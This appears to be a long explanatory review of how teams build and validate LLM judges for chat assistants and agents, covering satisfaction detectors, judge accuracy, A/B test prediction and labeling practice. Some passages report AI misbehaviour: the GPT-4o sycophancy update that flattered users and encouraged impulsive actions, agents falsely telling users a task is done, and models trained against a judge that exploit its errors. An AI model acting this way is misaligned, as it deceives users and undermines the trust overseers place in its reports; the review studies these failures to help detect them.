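*Yes, you can copy our eval setup* (Schäfer, 2026) describes how Langfuse monitors its own documentation chatbot. Judges check for disagreement, out-of-scope questions and cursing, while a simple program detects frustration by looking for messages in capital letters. If too many users disagree with the chatbot, the team gets an alert. People also regularly review both flagged conversations and general samples. The general samples matter most for checking the detectors, because they can reveal failures that none of the detectors flagged. Schäfer estimates that around 80% of the value, especially early on, comes from a person looking at the data. The post doesn't give the detectors' error rates.

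In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how the coding company Cursor uses a language model to read a user's response to the agent's first output and decide whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error report counts as a sign of failure. Both signals seem reasonable for coding, but a user might also move on after giving up, or paste in an error unrelated to the agent's work. Cursor also records how much of the agent's code the user keeps. Heule and Katz don't report how often the judge is right.

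In *TRACE*, Amazon researchers Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) use signs of user dissatisfaction to find which document or instruction caused an agent to fail. They developed the system on a confidential company agent but published results only for 75 synthetic traces, 60 with a dissatisfied user and 15 without. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on those 15, its true false-alarm rate could be around 20%. They estimate that the system could diagnose and fix over 80% of such failures, but this estimate applies to faults they planted themselves and needs testing on real ones.

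A user's correction doesn't always mean the reply was bad. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used a language model to find and explain friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in 250,000 conversations. It attributed 19% of cases to the user, mostly because the request left out something important, and 39% to the assistant. In the remaining 42%, the assistant misinterpreted an incomplete request, and the two problems compounded each other. A team that counted every such case as a bad reply would blame the assistant for many problems that began with an incomplete request. These percentages are based on a language model's judgments, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

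### The "perceived error" judge

LangChain, whose LangSmith product stores and analyzes traces, has trained a judge to detect one such event, the perceived error. *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks* (2026) defines this as a case where the user thinks the assistant made a mistake or produced something that needed correction. The judge looks for corrections, rejected actions, repeated requests and admissions of error by the assistant. LangChain deliberately excluded from the definition whether the answer was correct and whether the user was happy, so a customer who is furious about a correctly stated fee should not count.

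The company trained an open Qwen model on traces from its documentation assistant, then tested it on other traces from that assistant and on traces from Fleet, a tool for building agents. The first row below is calculated from the share of traces with a perceived error, which was 24% for the documentation assistant and 18% for Fleet.

| Judge | Documentation assistant (178 traces) | Fleet (184 traces) |
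|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | about 76% | about 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen before training | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen trained on the documentation assistant | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen trained on Fleet | 92.7% | 91.3% |

Training clearly helped, and the improvement carried over from one product to the other. But GPT-5.5 did better than the trained model on the documentation assistant, so LangChain overstates the result when it writes that the trained model outperforms all the larger ones. On Fleet, the trained model beat Opus by a single trace.

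LangChain also doesn't report precision or recall, so a team can't tell from the accuracy figures how many errors a judge catches or how many of its alarms are false. Fleet's test set should contain about 33 perceived errors, and a judge with 90.8% accuracy is wrong on 17 traces. If all 17 were missed errors, the judge would find only about half of the errors, but if all 17 were false alarms, it would find every error.

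Models also supplied most of the labels. LangChain asked a panel of models about each trace and accepted unanimous answers as correct. When the panel disagreed, a second panel reviewed the arguments, and people labeled only the traces that this panel couldn't agree on either. The 96% accuracy therefore mostly measures agreement with other models. If the models share a misreading, as the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study often did, a judge that repeats it is scored as correct. LangChain doesn't name the models on the panels, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 helped produce the labels it later matched closely.

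### Why high accuracy can go with poor prediction of ratings

None of this contradicts the weak results against customers' own ratings, such as those in Potteiger's study, where the judge missed about seven in ten low ratings. Even a perfect judge of perceived errors might predict satisfaction badly. Here is an invented set of 1,000 conversations in which 20% of users correct the assistant and 10% leave a bad rating:

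| | Bad rating | Good rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User corrects the assistant | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| User does not | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 160 users in the top row corrected the assistant once, got what they needed and were satisfied. The 60 users below them left politely and then gave a bad rating. A judge that flags every correction and nothing else is 100% accurate at detecting corrections. When the same flags are used to detect bad ratings, they catch 40 of 100, only 20% of them are right, and their correlation with the ratings is 0.17.

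Replacing the panels with people might not help either. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), annotators estimated how satisfied users had been with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.22 with the users' own ratings, so a model that reproduced those estimates exactly would have had the same low correlation.

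LangChain's judge also leaves out some of the users who matter most, those who read one bad answer and leave. The company selected only conversations in which the user wrote again after the assistant's reply, because the judge identifies perceived errors from the user's reaction. LangChain now offers the judge as a beta product, and according to its current documentation, a conversation must still have at least two traces. A falling rate of perceived errors could therefore mean that the assistant has improved or that more dissatisfied users are leaving after one answer.

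The documentation describes the judge's task more broadly than the original post. It lists an unresolved outcome as possible evidence and suggests using the judge to find failures that produced no explicit rating. That is a good use if a person then reads the conversation. On a dashboard, the label "perceived error" could easily lead a manager to think the number counts the assistant's actual mistakes.

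### When a cheap judge is enough

LangChain trained its own judge mainly to save money. It puts the savings at 10 to 100 times, depending on the volume of traces and the model the judge replaces, which could make it possible to judge every conversation instead of a small sample. The text-to-SQL team also ended up with a judge that was cheaper and better than its old one.

A detector can be even cheaper if the team has labeled examples of the failure it wants to find. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied false success, where an agent tells the user that a task is done when it isn't. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, the paper compared language-model judges with a small program that assigns weights to the words in a trace and passes them to a set of decision trees. Each method flagged the 10% of traces it ranked as most suspicious. The program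 caught 72% of the false successes. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13%, compared with the 10% that random picks would have caught.

The program needs about a millisecond per trace, and the judge about four seconds. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and according to the paper, neither method is precise enough to act without a person. The program also had the advantage of training on labeled examples of these simulated tasks. It may have learned wording specific to them, and a company would have to retrain it on its own failures. But false success is a serious problem for support teams, and a general-purpose judge was barely better than chance at detecting it here.

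Small language models can catch every fault simply by flagging every run. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters flagged every run in which an agent had used the wrong tool, but it also flagged every clean run, so its perfect recall didn't show that it could tell them apart. A judge with 14 billion parameters caught all the same faults and flagged none of the clean runs. A test that used only faulty runs would have scored these two judges equally. A third judge, which looked only at the outcome, flagged 34% of the runs with a wrong tool and 33% of the clean ones.

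## Whether judge scores predict what happens after release

A team choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know whether the version its judge scores higher will also do better with customers. A judge can agree well with human labels and still favor the version that does worse. The direct way to find out is to release both versions and compare the results.

### Scoring two versions, then releasing both

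The team first runs the old and new assistants on the same saved questions and has the judge grade the replies. If 80% of the old replies and 84% of the new ones pass, the judged gain is 4 points. The team then runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns each customer to one version, and compares an outcome such as the share of customers who have to write again within a week. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in the outcome can be attributed to the versions.

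A single release lets a team compare only one gain in judge score with one real gain, and a judge that always preferred the newer version would often be right by luck. The team needs many such comparisons, including some in which the judge preferred the old version.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, shows why agreement with human labels can't replace this test. Even a fairly accurate judge can get the direction of a change wrong if it makes slightly different errors on the two versions:

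| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are truly good | 63% | 65% |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| All replies that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new version is 2 points better, but the judge scores it 0.25 points worse. Grading more replies would make the judge's estimate more precise, but the estimate would still wrongly favor the old version.

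Random error, by contrast, makes a good judge look less useful than it is. In another of Schultzberg's examples, judged gains explain 60% of the variation in real gains, but a team comparing its noisy estimates of both would see only 24%. A weak correlation in a company's release records is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a judge. If the team knows how large the noise is, it can use statistical methods to correct for it.

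### Nubank's support agents

In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) give a detailed comparison for customer support. They work at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, and their main example is an agent that answers customers who ask where their new card is.

Each judge checks one thing, such as whether the agent collected a complete delivery address. Three operations analysts labeled between 90 and 888 conversations per judge and explained their verdicts in writing. The majority verdict became the label. A program then repeatedly rewrote the judge prompt, using a second model to criticize the judge's errors based on the analysts' explanations. The prompt for the address judge grew from about 12 lines to about 80. With the short prompt, the judge had failed the agent for not asking for an address even when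 the customer only wanted to track a card.

The table shows how often the judges matched the analysts on conversations that the tuning had not used.

| What the judge checks | Always giving the commoner verdict | First prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting the address | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking the delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
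| Conciseness | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Tuning helped every judge, but the highest score, 89% on the address test, is also the least certain because the test had only about 27 conversations. The judge got 24 verdicts right, three more than a program that always gave the more common verdict. The results table omits a fifth judge, which checked whether the agent fully resolved the request. That check probably matters most to customers.

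Gupta and colleagues also report high values of kappa, but these measure agreement between judge models, not with the analysts. On card reissue, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.745 after tuning, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. The clearer rubric evidently made the models read the conversations in a similar way. They can still share mistakes, and the tuned judge disagreed with the analysts on 18% of these conversations. (The paper attributes the initial 0 to GPT-4.1-mini giving every conversation the same verdict. That doesn't fit the 78% in the table, because a constant verdict would have scored about 51%.)

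The team released ten variants of the card agent, starting each at 1% of traffic. It tracked the self-service rate, which is the share of requests resolved without a human agent, and a customer score based on asking people right after a support contact how likely they were to recommend the service. Compared with the first version, which could only look up articles and transfer customers to staff, the self-service rate rose by 29 percentage points and the customer score by 37 points. The final customer score was 10 points below that of expert human agents.

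Variants with fewer judged failures also had higher customer scores. The two best variants cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and had the largest gains in customer score. Another variant showed very little improvement on either measure. Moving the agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 also improved both measures, although the judges rated the GPT-5 answers as wordier.

This is good evidence that the judges guided the team toward better variants, but weaker evidence that they could replace the release tests. Later variants could reissue cards themselves, a change so useful that almost any sensible measure would have detected it. The team also used the judges to screen out unpromising variants before release. If a judge wrongly rejected a good variant, no customer tried it, so the comparison could not reveal the error.

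The size of a judged gain was also a poor guide to the customer gain in Nubank's other products.

| Agent | Fall in judged failures | Gain in customer score | Gain in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points | 2.9 points |
| Credit limits | 11.3 and 15.0 points on two judges | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |

The judges differ between products, so a point on one judge's scale isn't equivalent to a point on another's. A team still couldn't use one agent's results to forecast how much customers would like the next one. Customer scores also depend on which customers the agent keeps. Gupta and colleagues note that an agent can raise its score by passing angry customers and hard cases to staff. That probably doesn't explain these gains, because the self-service rate also rose.

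### Search and advertising: the same direction, different sizes

At Snap, which runs Snapchat, a judge rates whether advertised products match a user's interests. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its scores with the results of four A/B tests of systems that select products. Two of the systems look for products with similar content, and two learn from what users click and buy. The gains in judge scores below are converted from the paper's logarithms.

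| New version | Judged relevance | Click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based, first | +37% | +0.15% | +1.5% |
| Content-based, second | +50% | +0.21% | +5.0% |
| Engagement-based, first | +17% | +0.35% | +2.6% |
| Engagement-based, second | +15% | +0.21% | +2.2% |

The judge got the direction right all four times, but so would a judge that always picked the new version, because every version in the table was an improvement. The sizes of the judged gains don't match the gains after release well. The first content-based version had more than twice the judged gain of the first engagement-based one, but smaller gains in both clicks and conversions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the engagement-based versions also being tuned to work better with the program that ranks the ads afterwards. A judge that scores only whether a product fits the user would miss that improvement.

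The same paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between judged relevance and a measure of how often the selected products were the ones people bought. The correlation covers six very different selection methods, one of them close to random. A release decision usually requires choosing between two good methods, which is much harder than telling a good method from a random one. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes the same limit in search, where judges can reproduce the overall ranking of systems but can't reliably identify the best ones.

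Judgments from a language model can still improve a product after release. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) describes adding such judgments to the training data for the App Store's search ranking. In a worldwide A/B test, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%, which was small but statistically significant. The gain was largest for rare searches, where there is little user behavior to learn from.

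*TaoSR1* (2025) reports a different result from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. People compared search results for 2,000 queries and rated the new system's more relevant, but purchases stayed about level in the A/B test. Because people made these ratings, a model judge's errors can't explain the mismatch. The new results may still have been better for shoppers, who could have found the right product sooner without buying more.

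An A/B test can also succeed without testing the judge's scores. Netflix uses judges to filter short explanations of why it recommends a title. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared members who saw the filtered explanations with members who saw none. Over five weeks, viewing of titles new to the member rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3%. The explanations therefore seem useful, but the test can't show whether those with better verdicts were more useful. Testing that would require showing some members explanations the judge had rejected, which Netflix would have good reason to avoid.

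### When judges hardly predict the winner

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 330 past A/B tests of web pages. The judge looked at screenshots of both versions and predicted which had won. Its kappa with the actual winners was 0.14. On the tests with a statistically significant winner, it was 0.11, which was within the margin of error of zero. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells a tool for this kind of prediction, so it had little incentive to report such a weak result.

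Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, and a more expensive model was no better at predicting which page won. The judges' scores evidently reflected similar standards for a good page, but those standards were only weakly related to which page won. Fifteen human experts also agreed with one another fairly well (0.53) but predicted the winners no better than chance.

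When the judge was allowed to abstain if its repeated votes were split, kappa rose to about 0.3 on the half of the tests it still answered. On new tests, however, the judge was unanimous 33 times and right in 76% of those cases, while always choosing the changed page would have been right in 94%. This follow-up was too small to settle whether abstaining helps, but it gives good reason to doubt that a unanimous judge is reliable.

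Schultzberg found an even weaker relationship in 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy. After correction for noise, differences in the judge's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in how the headlines affected clicks. The judge had rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, but a headline can attract clicks by leaving out the main point. The scores were quite precise, but they measured the wrong quality for predicting clicks. A support team would make the same mistake if it graded assistants on politeness to find out which one solves more problems.

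Nubank's judges had an easier task because they checked whether the agent had done specific things that customers needed, and some of the changes between variants were large. A judge is probably least useful for predicting small differences that depend on customers' tastes.

### What can change after the first comparison

A judge that predicted past releases well may stop doing so, and the simplest cause is a change to the judge. *Dear Algo* (2026) argues that a validation result applies to the complete setup, including the model version, prompt, rating scale and threshold. Nubank reports a kappa of 0.745 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, even with the tuned prompt. If each model gives about half the conversations a failing grade, the two would disagree on about one conversation in eight. A new judge can also shift the scores, as in the financial study by Ye and colleagues, so a team should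 grade both versions of its assistant with the same judge.

The product may also change while a test is running. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a 54-day live test of a new way for a design agent to sample ideas. Partway through, the team upgraded the model that generates the designs, which moved the baseline figures far more than the new sampling did. Simply comparing the weeks before and after would have been badly misleading, so the team needed a control group running at the same time. The length of the test also mattered, because an increase in users' corrections that appeared in a nine-day interim analysis was gone by the end.

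Netflix checks for drift each week by having at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. The system raises an alert if the judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The absence of alerts during the five-week test is reassuring, but five weeks is too short to show how the judge will perform over a year of changes. The limit also loosens when the raters disagree more. This makes hard cases less likely to trigger an alert, but it could also hide a real decline in the judge's performance.

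The weekly reading also revealed problems that the agreement figures did not show, such as explanations that passed every required check but were confusing. When a problem recurs, Kong and colleagues rewrite the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. A support team would have to do the same quickly after a policy change, because Shah and colleagues found that judges tend to trust an outdated record.

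Drift becomes much harder to detect once a team trusts its judge enough to release high-scoring versions without A/B tests. Schultzberg points out that the team then learns nothing about how customers respond to those versions. It still tests versions with middling scores, but their results can stay the same while the high-scoring versions get worse. The team can detect this by running A/B tests on a random sample of the high-scoring versions.

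### When a system learns its judge's mistakes

A judge's scores become less trustworthy when a team uses them to improve the system they measure. Meta offers AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training judges to predict which of two replies human annotators would find more engaging, then training the chat model behind these characters to produce replies that score well. Meta compared each new version with the previous one in a seven-day A/B test, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

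Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the judge picked its replies over the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. But the average activity of people who used the characters fell by 2.9%, and the share of days on which they used them hardly changed. Training had raised the chat model's win rate with the judge through changes that didn't appeal to users.

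Before the release, the judge preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers, a warning that the apparent improvement depended on where the conversations came from. Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures as a sign of trouble and tries to keep the judge's preference for a new version below 65%. The next three versions increased engagement again. One failure is weak evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%, but checking results on a second, different set of conversations seems useful for any team that tunes against a judge. Meta's goal was to increase engagement, and more time spent chatting doesn't show that users were better off.

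*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a small example in which a legal model's automatic score and the correctness of its answers moved in opposite directions. The model was being trained to earn a higher score, and a separate test of 84 questions measured correctness.

| Training step | Automatic score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

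A measure of how lawyerly the answers looked rose over the same steps. By the end of training, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had gone from right to wrong, and only 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A team that watched only the automatic score would have thought training was going well.

A team can check whether a system has learned to exploit its judge by grading it with a second model that played no part in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes experiments in which Gao and colleagues used the gap between the two scores to measure how far a system had exploited the first judge. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the team still needs some human labels or customer outcomes.

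Teams can run into this problem without training a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds evidence of it when people use scores to select answers or revise prompts. A team that tries 50 prompts and keeps the one its judge scores highest may be choosing it partly because of the judge's errors. The text being graded can also influence the judge's score without being any better.

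Pinterest uses a language model judge to measure how A/B tests affect the relevance of search results, and the judge gives the same grade as a person on a five-point scale 73.7% of the time. The company sensibly limits the risk of possible bias by still using human labels when a test involves a change to the relevance-ranking model itself (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*). A support team could do the same by having people grade any version whose prompt or training relied on the judge.

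### The GPT-4o release that users liked

An A/B test is only as informative as the outcome it measures. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

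OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its checks. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

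A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. The A/B test also relied partly on these ratings, so it rewarded some of the same behavior as the training. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

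Comparing offline scores with the A/B test would not have revealed the problem, because both favored the update. Something similar could happen in customer support if an assistant agrees with every complaint and promises refunds it can't deliver. The judge may score the replies as helpful and customers may rate them highly, and the company will learn about the fault only when the refunds don't arrive.

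After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating faults such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to send some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs. Expert testers may matter more for catching a different fault, since only they noticed something wrong before there was a test for it.

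## What surveys and user studies say about how teams build judges

Few companies describe their checks as openly as OpenAI did after the sycophancy episode. Surveys cover far more teams but in much less detail, and companies that sell evaluation tools sponsor many of these surveys.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

Singh and colleagues write in their voice-agent paper that 92% of teams in a recent survey run judges inside their continuous integration and deployment pipelines, the automated steps that test and release software. They cite a blog post by an employee of Galileo, which sells evaluation software. The October 2024 version of that post, Bhavsar's *LLM-as-a-Judge vs Human Evaluation* (2024), contains no survey and no such figure. Singh and colleagues date the post 2026, so Galileo may have added the figure later. The 92% is not usable evidence without details of who was surveyed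 and what they were asked.

Galileo surveyed more than 500 enterprise AI practitioners for *The State of Eval Engineering Report* (2026). *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026*, by Wells, reports that 67% of teams use judges. That is 25 points below the claimed 92% who run a judge in every release, even though it also counts teams that use judges less often.

Singh and colleagues add that teams using judges well report over twice the reliability of teams that avoid them. This claim probably comes from the same survey, which instead compared teams by how much of their system they tested, using any method. Among teams whose tests covered 90–100% of their system, 70.3% reported excellent reliability, 2.2 times the 32.4% among teams with less than 50% coverage. These figures also don't show that testing caused the difference, since a simple, stable product is easier both to test fully and to call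 reliable.

Galileo describes another number from the survey differently in two posts. In *Why 93% of AI Teams Struggle with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wells reports that 93% of the teams using judges have major reliability problems and that 42.4% cite consistency, meaning that the same input gets different scores. The announcement of a Galileo webinar, *How the Top 15% Approach AI Evals* (2026), instead gives 93% as the share struggling with consistency. Wells also compares the 42.4% to a test pipeline that passes only 42% of the time on the same code, although it is a share of teams and not a pass rate.

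Teams can notice inconsistency without any human labels, which may explain why they complain about it. They won't complain about a judge that is wrong in the same way every time until somebody checks it.

### What other surveys asked

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on a public survey from November and December 2025. A Chinese-language summary, *AI Agent Development Status and Trend Summary* (2025), puts the number of responses at 1,340 and warns that many came from people who already use LangChain's tools. For *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), the news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 companies in June 2026. The companies each had at least 100 employees and chose to take part, according to Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap*.

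| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo | More than 500 enterprise practitioners | 67% of teams use judges |
| LangChain | 1,340, many of them LangChain users | 53.3% use judges, 59.8% use human review |
| VentureBeat | 157 companies | 5% fully trust automated evaluation |

LangChain's percentages seem to cover only organizations that run evaluations, so the share of all respondents who use judges would be lower. Judges are clearly common, but between half and two thirds of teams is a more defensible estimate than 92%. Even that estimate applies only to teams that answer surveys like these.

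These figures don't show how many teams check their judge against human judgments. If LangChain's two percentages cover the same organizations, between 13% and 53% of them use both judges and human review. Even those teams may have people read one set of conversations and the judge another, in which case they can't tell whether the two agree.

Respondents to VentureBeat's survey most often said the weakness of their evaluations was that they didn't match real-world outcomes. Half had released an agent that passed their company's evaluations and then failed a customer. Two thirds still allowed some releases based on automated evaluation alone or were working toward doing so. These questions covered all automated evaluation, not just judges.

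VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that the share of companies with full trust nearly tripled from 5% in June to July, while the share whose approved agent had failed a customer stayed just under half. Most of the increase came from companies that reported no such failure. Some of them may have good tests, and others may not have found their failures yet. The June figure represents only about eight companies, so a different mix of respondents could account for part of the rise.

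### People change their criteria while they grade

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes how nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, turns them into code or judge prompts, and asks the user to grade some outputs so that it can pick the checks that best match the grades. As they graded, the practitioners added criteria for new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out the criteria partly by grading. This is a problem for teams that follow the usual plan of writing the rubric first, labeling some conversations by it and then comparing the judge with the labels, because the rubric may change once they start labeling.

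A good judge can look bad if an expert's criteria change during labeling. Suppose an expert labels 100 conversations for whether the customer was upset. At first the expert counts only open anger, but after 50 conversations also starts to count customers who have to ask the same question three times. Six of the first 50 conversations contain such a customer but are still labeled "not upset". The expert labels 14 of the 100 customers as upset. A judge that applies the final rule perfectly flags those 14 and the other six. Its measured precision is 70% because the six outdated labels make correct flags count as false alarms.

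A rubric written in advance is therefore best treated as a draft. The expert can revise it while reading, then relabel the earlier cases before anyone measures the judge. But labelers also change their standards when they are tired, so a changed verdict is not always an improvement. To check, a team can mix 20 of the early conversations back in without their old labels. If verdicts change, the labels are just noisy unless the expert can state the new rule, which then belongs in the rubric.

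A study of nine people using one tool can show that criteria drift happens, but not how many verdicts it affects. Later evidence is mostly indirect. Netflix's weekly readings turned up explanations that met every written requirement but still confused people, and the team then rewrote its guidelines. This is consistent with criteria drift, but a proper test would have one group write its rubric before reading outputs and another write its rubric afterward, then compare how well each rubric predicts something outside the grading, such as customers' own ratings.

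### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some disagreements remain even after raters agree on the rubric. A customer who writes "fine, whatever" may be upset or just ending the chat, and a careful reader could accept either interpretation. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labeling tasks force people to pick one answer, and people and LLM judges may differ in how they choose.

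In an invented set of 100 conversations, the right verdict on whether the customer is upset is clear in 70, and either verdict is defensible in the other 30. When forced to choose, people call the customer "not upset" in 24 of those 30. Judge A calls the customer upset in all 30, and judge B in none.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 70 clear conversations | 68 | 60 |
| Matches the forced label on the other 30 | 6 | 24 |
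| Agreement with forced labels | 74% | 84% |
| Verdicts a careful reader could accept | 98% | 90% |

Judge B makes five times as many real mistakes, but a team that relies on forced labels would choose it. In experiments on 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge with forced labels can lead to one that performs about 30% worse than the judge chosen with their own method. In their method, people mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and the judge counts as right if it gives any of them.

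One weakness of this method is that a hurried labeler can mark both verdicts as reasonable for every conversation, which gives every judge a score of 100%. Dropping the 30 ambiguous conversations would also put judge A ahead, at 97% to 86%, but it would hide how each judge handles them. In production, if 15 of the 70 clear conversations involve an upset customer, a dashboard could reasonably report upset customers in anywhere from 15% to 45% of all conversations, depending on how the judge treats the ambiguous ones.

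Most practical guides take a different view of hard cases. In *AI Evals*, a Q&A for people who build AI products, Husain and Shankar treat difficulty choosing between pass and fail as a sign that the definition needs work. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

Which view is right depends on why the case is hard. A company can write into the rubric that "fine, whatever" doesn't count as upset, which makes judge A's verdicts on such messages errors. This is often sensible for routing, where every conversation has to go somewhere. But the rule only makes the labels agree, so a team that wants to know how the customer actually felt still needs to treat the case as uncertain.

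### What the published advice rests on

Husain and Shankar base their advice on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and they warn that the advice consists of "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". An earlier guide by Husain, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, draws on work with over 30 companies. This experience is extensive, but it has no comparison group, and companies that pay for help may have unusual problems.

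Husain and Shankar recommend that, before building a judge, teams collect about 100 varied traces and read at least the first 30 without a model's help. The reader writes free-form notes on what went wrong in each trace, usually covering only the first failure because later ones often result from it. The team then groups the notes into types of failure, counts them, and keeps reading until new traces reveal no new types. The team builds judges only for failures that remain after simple fixes. Anthropic's guide also suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures.

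The criteria-drift study supports this advice, but the two aren't independent because Shankar worked on both. The text-to-SQL audit is a separate example, in which analysts found the judge's fault by reading what it had flagged. The specific numbers, such as 30 and 100, come from experience.

Practitioners disagree about how much a model should help with the labels. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests having a model draft labels and reasons for experts to correct, because verifying is faster. Husain and Shankar keep the first pass manual because a model's guesses can bias the reader. The MT-Bench study gives some support to their concern, since some people in it were willing to change their verdicts after seeing GPT-4's reasoning. A team that validates a judge against model-drafted labels may end up measuring how much the drafts swayed the experts.

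**Each judge should answer one yes/no question.** Husain and Shankar prefer yes/no verdicts because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to default to middle scores. In Galileo's *Why Is Your LLM-as-a-Judge Inconsistent?*, Wells credits better question design for a 23% accuracy gain by ChainPoll, the company's own method, over single calls to GPT-4. But according to Bhavsar, ChainPoll also has the model reason step by step, asks it several times and averages the answers into a score. Any of these could explain the gain, so it is weak support for yes/no questions.

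The evidence for separate questions is better. When Hong and Potteiger asked for five satisfaction scores in one prompt, the scores were nearly interchangeable. Anthropic's guide also recommends a separate judge for each quality. The cost is that false alarms add up, as with MagicSchool's 21 judges. Husain and Shankar suggest summarizing many checks by a "pass all" rate, the share of replies that pass every one. With ten judges that each pass 95% of good replies, a flawless assistant would have a pass-all rate of

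$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

if the judges' mistakes were independent. A manager who saw 60% would probably conclude that the product was in trouble.

Husain and Shankar recommend letting one domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator," make the decisions, and they consider one enough for most small and medium-sized companies. The expert settles disputes quickly and gives the judge a single standard to learn. For larger organizations, they allow several labelers, who grade independently before discussing their differences.

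This advice rests on experience, and the voice-agent study shows its risk. A team with only one labeler would never see how much labelers can differ. Singh and colleagues took their human scores from one of three annotators. In one retail setup, that annotator counted an average of 1.4 turns for the assistant to recover from an error, while the other two counted 2.5 and 2.4. GPT-5's count works out to about 1.75, which is too high by the first annotator's standard and too low by the others'. In another setup, one annotator's score for reaching the goal was 0.65, while the other two gave 0.20 and 0.26.

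One expert can reasonably decide whether a reply follows the refund policy, but knows no better than any other reader of the transcript whether a customer was upset. A company that wants one decision-maker can still have a second person label a sample.

Husain and Shankar advise against giving every judge the full trace. To find out what a judge needs, they suggest removing one piece of context at a time and checking whether agreement with the labels falls. Of all the advice here, this has the most direct experimental support. Kumar and colleagues found that a small relevant part of the source worked nearly as well as the whole, and that misleading additions made results worse.

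Their view that a team can usually use the same model to write and grade replies has less support. They argue that what matters is the judge's agreement with human labels, and those labels would show if the judge was too lenient with the current assistant. But labels for the current assistant's replies can't show whether the judge would favor its own model's replies in a later comparison with an assistant built on a rival's model.

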